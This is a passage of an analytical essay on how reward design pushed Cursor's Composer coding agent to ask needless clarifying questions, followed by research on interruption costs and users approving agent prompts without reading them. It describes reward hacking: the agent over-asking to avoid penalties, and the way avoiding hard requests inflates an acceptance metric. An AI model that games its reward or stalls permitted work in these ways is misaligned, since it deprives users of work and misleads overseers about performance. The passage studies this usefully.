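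In this invented example, the incentive to ask does reverse, at p = 0.5. To match Cursor's description more closely, suppose a kept edit earns 0 and a rejected one −1. Editing then earns −(1 − p) on average, which is never more than the zero earned by asking, so asking scores at least as well on every request. Cursor's real reward had other parts and was probably less extreme.

Scoring whole conversations is also difficult. If a conversation that ends without an edit scores 0, the agent can still avoid a negative score by asking a question and never finishing. But a score of −1 would sometimes penalize the agent wrongly, because some users only want an explanation and others close the editor for unrelated reasons. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as tasks get longer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That would bring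 the reward closer to the one in the third row.

### What the episode shows about training

Cursor doesn't say how often Composer asked questions before, during or after the episode, how many of the questions were useful, or how it changed the reward. Stable editing rates don't show that Composer now asks at the right times, because it could edit as often as before while asking about the wrong requests.

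The published gains don't settle this either, because an agent can improve such figures by avoiding difficult work. Suppose an agent gets 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones, and users keep 90% of its edits on the easy requests and 40% on the hard ones. If it makes an edit for every request, users keep 70 of 100. If it responds to the hard requests with questions and never edits, users keep 54 of 60. The share of edits kept rises from 70% to 90%, but users get 16 fewer useful edits. Cursor doesn't explain how it calculated this share, or whether it measured the gains before or after correcting the reward.

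Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the next version's training included extra rewards for communication, and how the company added others when it noticed unwanted habits. Cursor also tested separately how the model handled ambiguous requests and whether it edited code when it should only have answered a question, but the report gives no scores for these tests.

Composer 2's reward also had a penalty for effort,

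C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x combines the amount of text, the number of tool calls and the number of turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first unit of effort costs 0.83 and the hundredth only 0.10. If questions count towards x, this penalty discourages them much more on short jobs than on long ones. The burden on the person answering wouldn't shrink in the same way.

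Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, and that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want. The episode shows how much depends on that condition. Users presumably disliked the needless questions, but the reward didn't reflect their annoyance strongly enough to stop the model from asking, so Cursor's staff had to catch the problem by noticing that the editing rate was falling.

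The case is also evidence against the idea that training on coding tasks makes a model permanently reluctant to ask. Composer had practised in simulated environments, but it still learned to ask too much when the reward didn't penalise questions. Depending on what the reward leaves out, reinforcement learning can favour acting, as it can on fully specified tasks, or asking, as it did with Composer. The episode doesn't show whether the simulated tasks had made Composer ask less, because Cursor didn't compare it with a version that had never trained on them.

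### What a question costs the user

The 0.1 in these examples is arbitrary. Research on interruptions gives a better idea of how much a question disrupts the user, though most of it predates AI agents.

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 people, mostly students, answer emails as if they managed a company's staff. In some rounds, a "supervisor" interrupted them with a question roughly every two minutes. Not counting the time spent on the questions, people finished the emails in a little over 20 minutes when interrupted and in 22.8 minutes when left alone. They made no more errors when interrupted, though they wrote somewhat shorter emails. But their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration and effort. A developer who measured only speed and errors would have missed this added strain.

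Questions about staffing, the subject of the emails, were about as stressful as questions about the company party. An agent's clarifying question may therefore burden the user even when it is about their own project.

The timing of an interruption greatly affects how disruptive it is. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people short computer tasks and added small extra ones, either in the middle of a task or between two. Compared with people interrupted between tasks, those interrupted in the middle took 3–27% longer on the main tasks, made twice as many errors and reported 31–106% more annoyance. An agent could often make a question less disruptive by holding it until the user finishes something, if it has other work to do in the meantime.

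Programmers may need longer to recover from an interruption than people doing half-minute exercises. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers. In sessions that included editing, programmers made their first edit within a minute only 10% of the time, and took more than half an hour about 30% of the time. These figures overstate the delay a quick question would cause, because each session followed a break of at least 15 minutes, whatever the reason, and programmers spent some of the time before their first edit on ordinary reading or debugging.

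People's own reports may not show how much interruptions burden them either. In *Breaking the Flow*, Ma, Huang and Leach interrupted 20 students during programming exercises. The students reported more stress when they were interrupted in person, but their wristbands measured less.

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 15 professional developers who used a code editor for five days of real work. The editor's AI assistant sometimes offered help unprompted. The developers took up 52% of the offers made just after they had saved a finished piece of work to the project's history. When the assistant stepped in because a request was ambiguous, they took up 46% of its offers, dismissed 23% and ignored the rest. They dismissed 62% of the offers made after they had rejected one of its edits. An agent has good reason to ask what the user wanted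 after a rejected edit, but that also seems to be a bad time to ask. However, the assistant was offering suggestions, and people might respond differently to a question that the agent needed answered. The study also included only 35 ambiguous requests.

An unanswered question also delays the work. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports that developers who ran several agents at once sometimes did not notice when one had stalled or needed input.

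### Approving without reading

Too many requests can also make people stop reading them. Most of the evidence concerns permission prompts. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands they approve are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

An experiment in the same article gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing most prompts with an automatic check. Neither point readily explains why testers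 refused less often after seeing more prompts.

A clarifying question is harder to answer without thinking, because the user usually has to choose or write something. But if attention to questions fell in the same proportion, from 17 to 5, a question worth 0.3 at the start of a session would be worth about 0.09 later on, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for asking it. A fixed penalty per question doesn't account for how a needless question reduces the value of the ones that follow.

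Some users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and in 80 of them the actions were approved automatically. Some of these users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

Many users still want agents to ask when instructions are unclear. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Although 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. That share was 66% among developers who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, and 40% among the rest. Users of Claude Code also reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they seem to pay attention when a request gives them something to judge.

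*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners. It concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and advises against treating it as a stable preference. This matters for a company that trains on its users' responses, because if someone tired of answering questions keeps an edit without reading it, a reward like the one in the example gives the agent +1 even if the edit isn't what they wanted.
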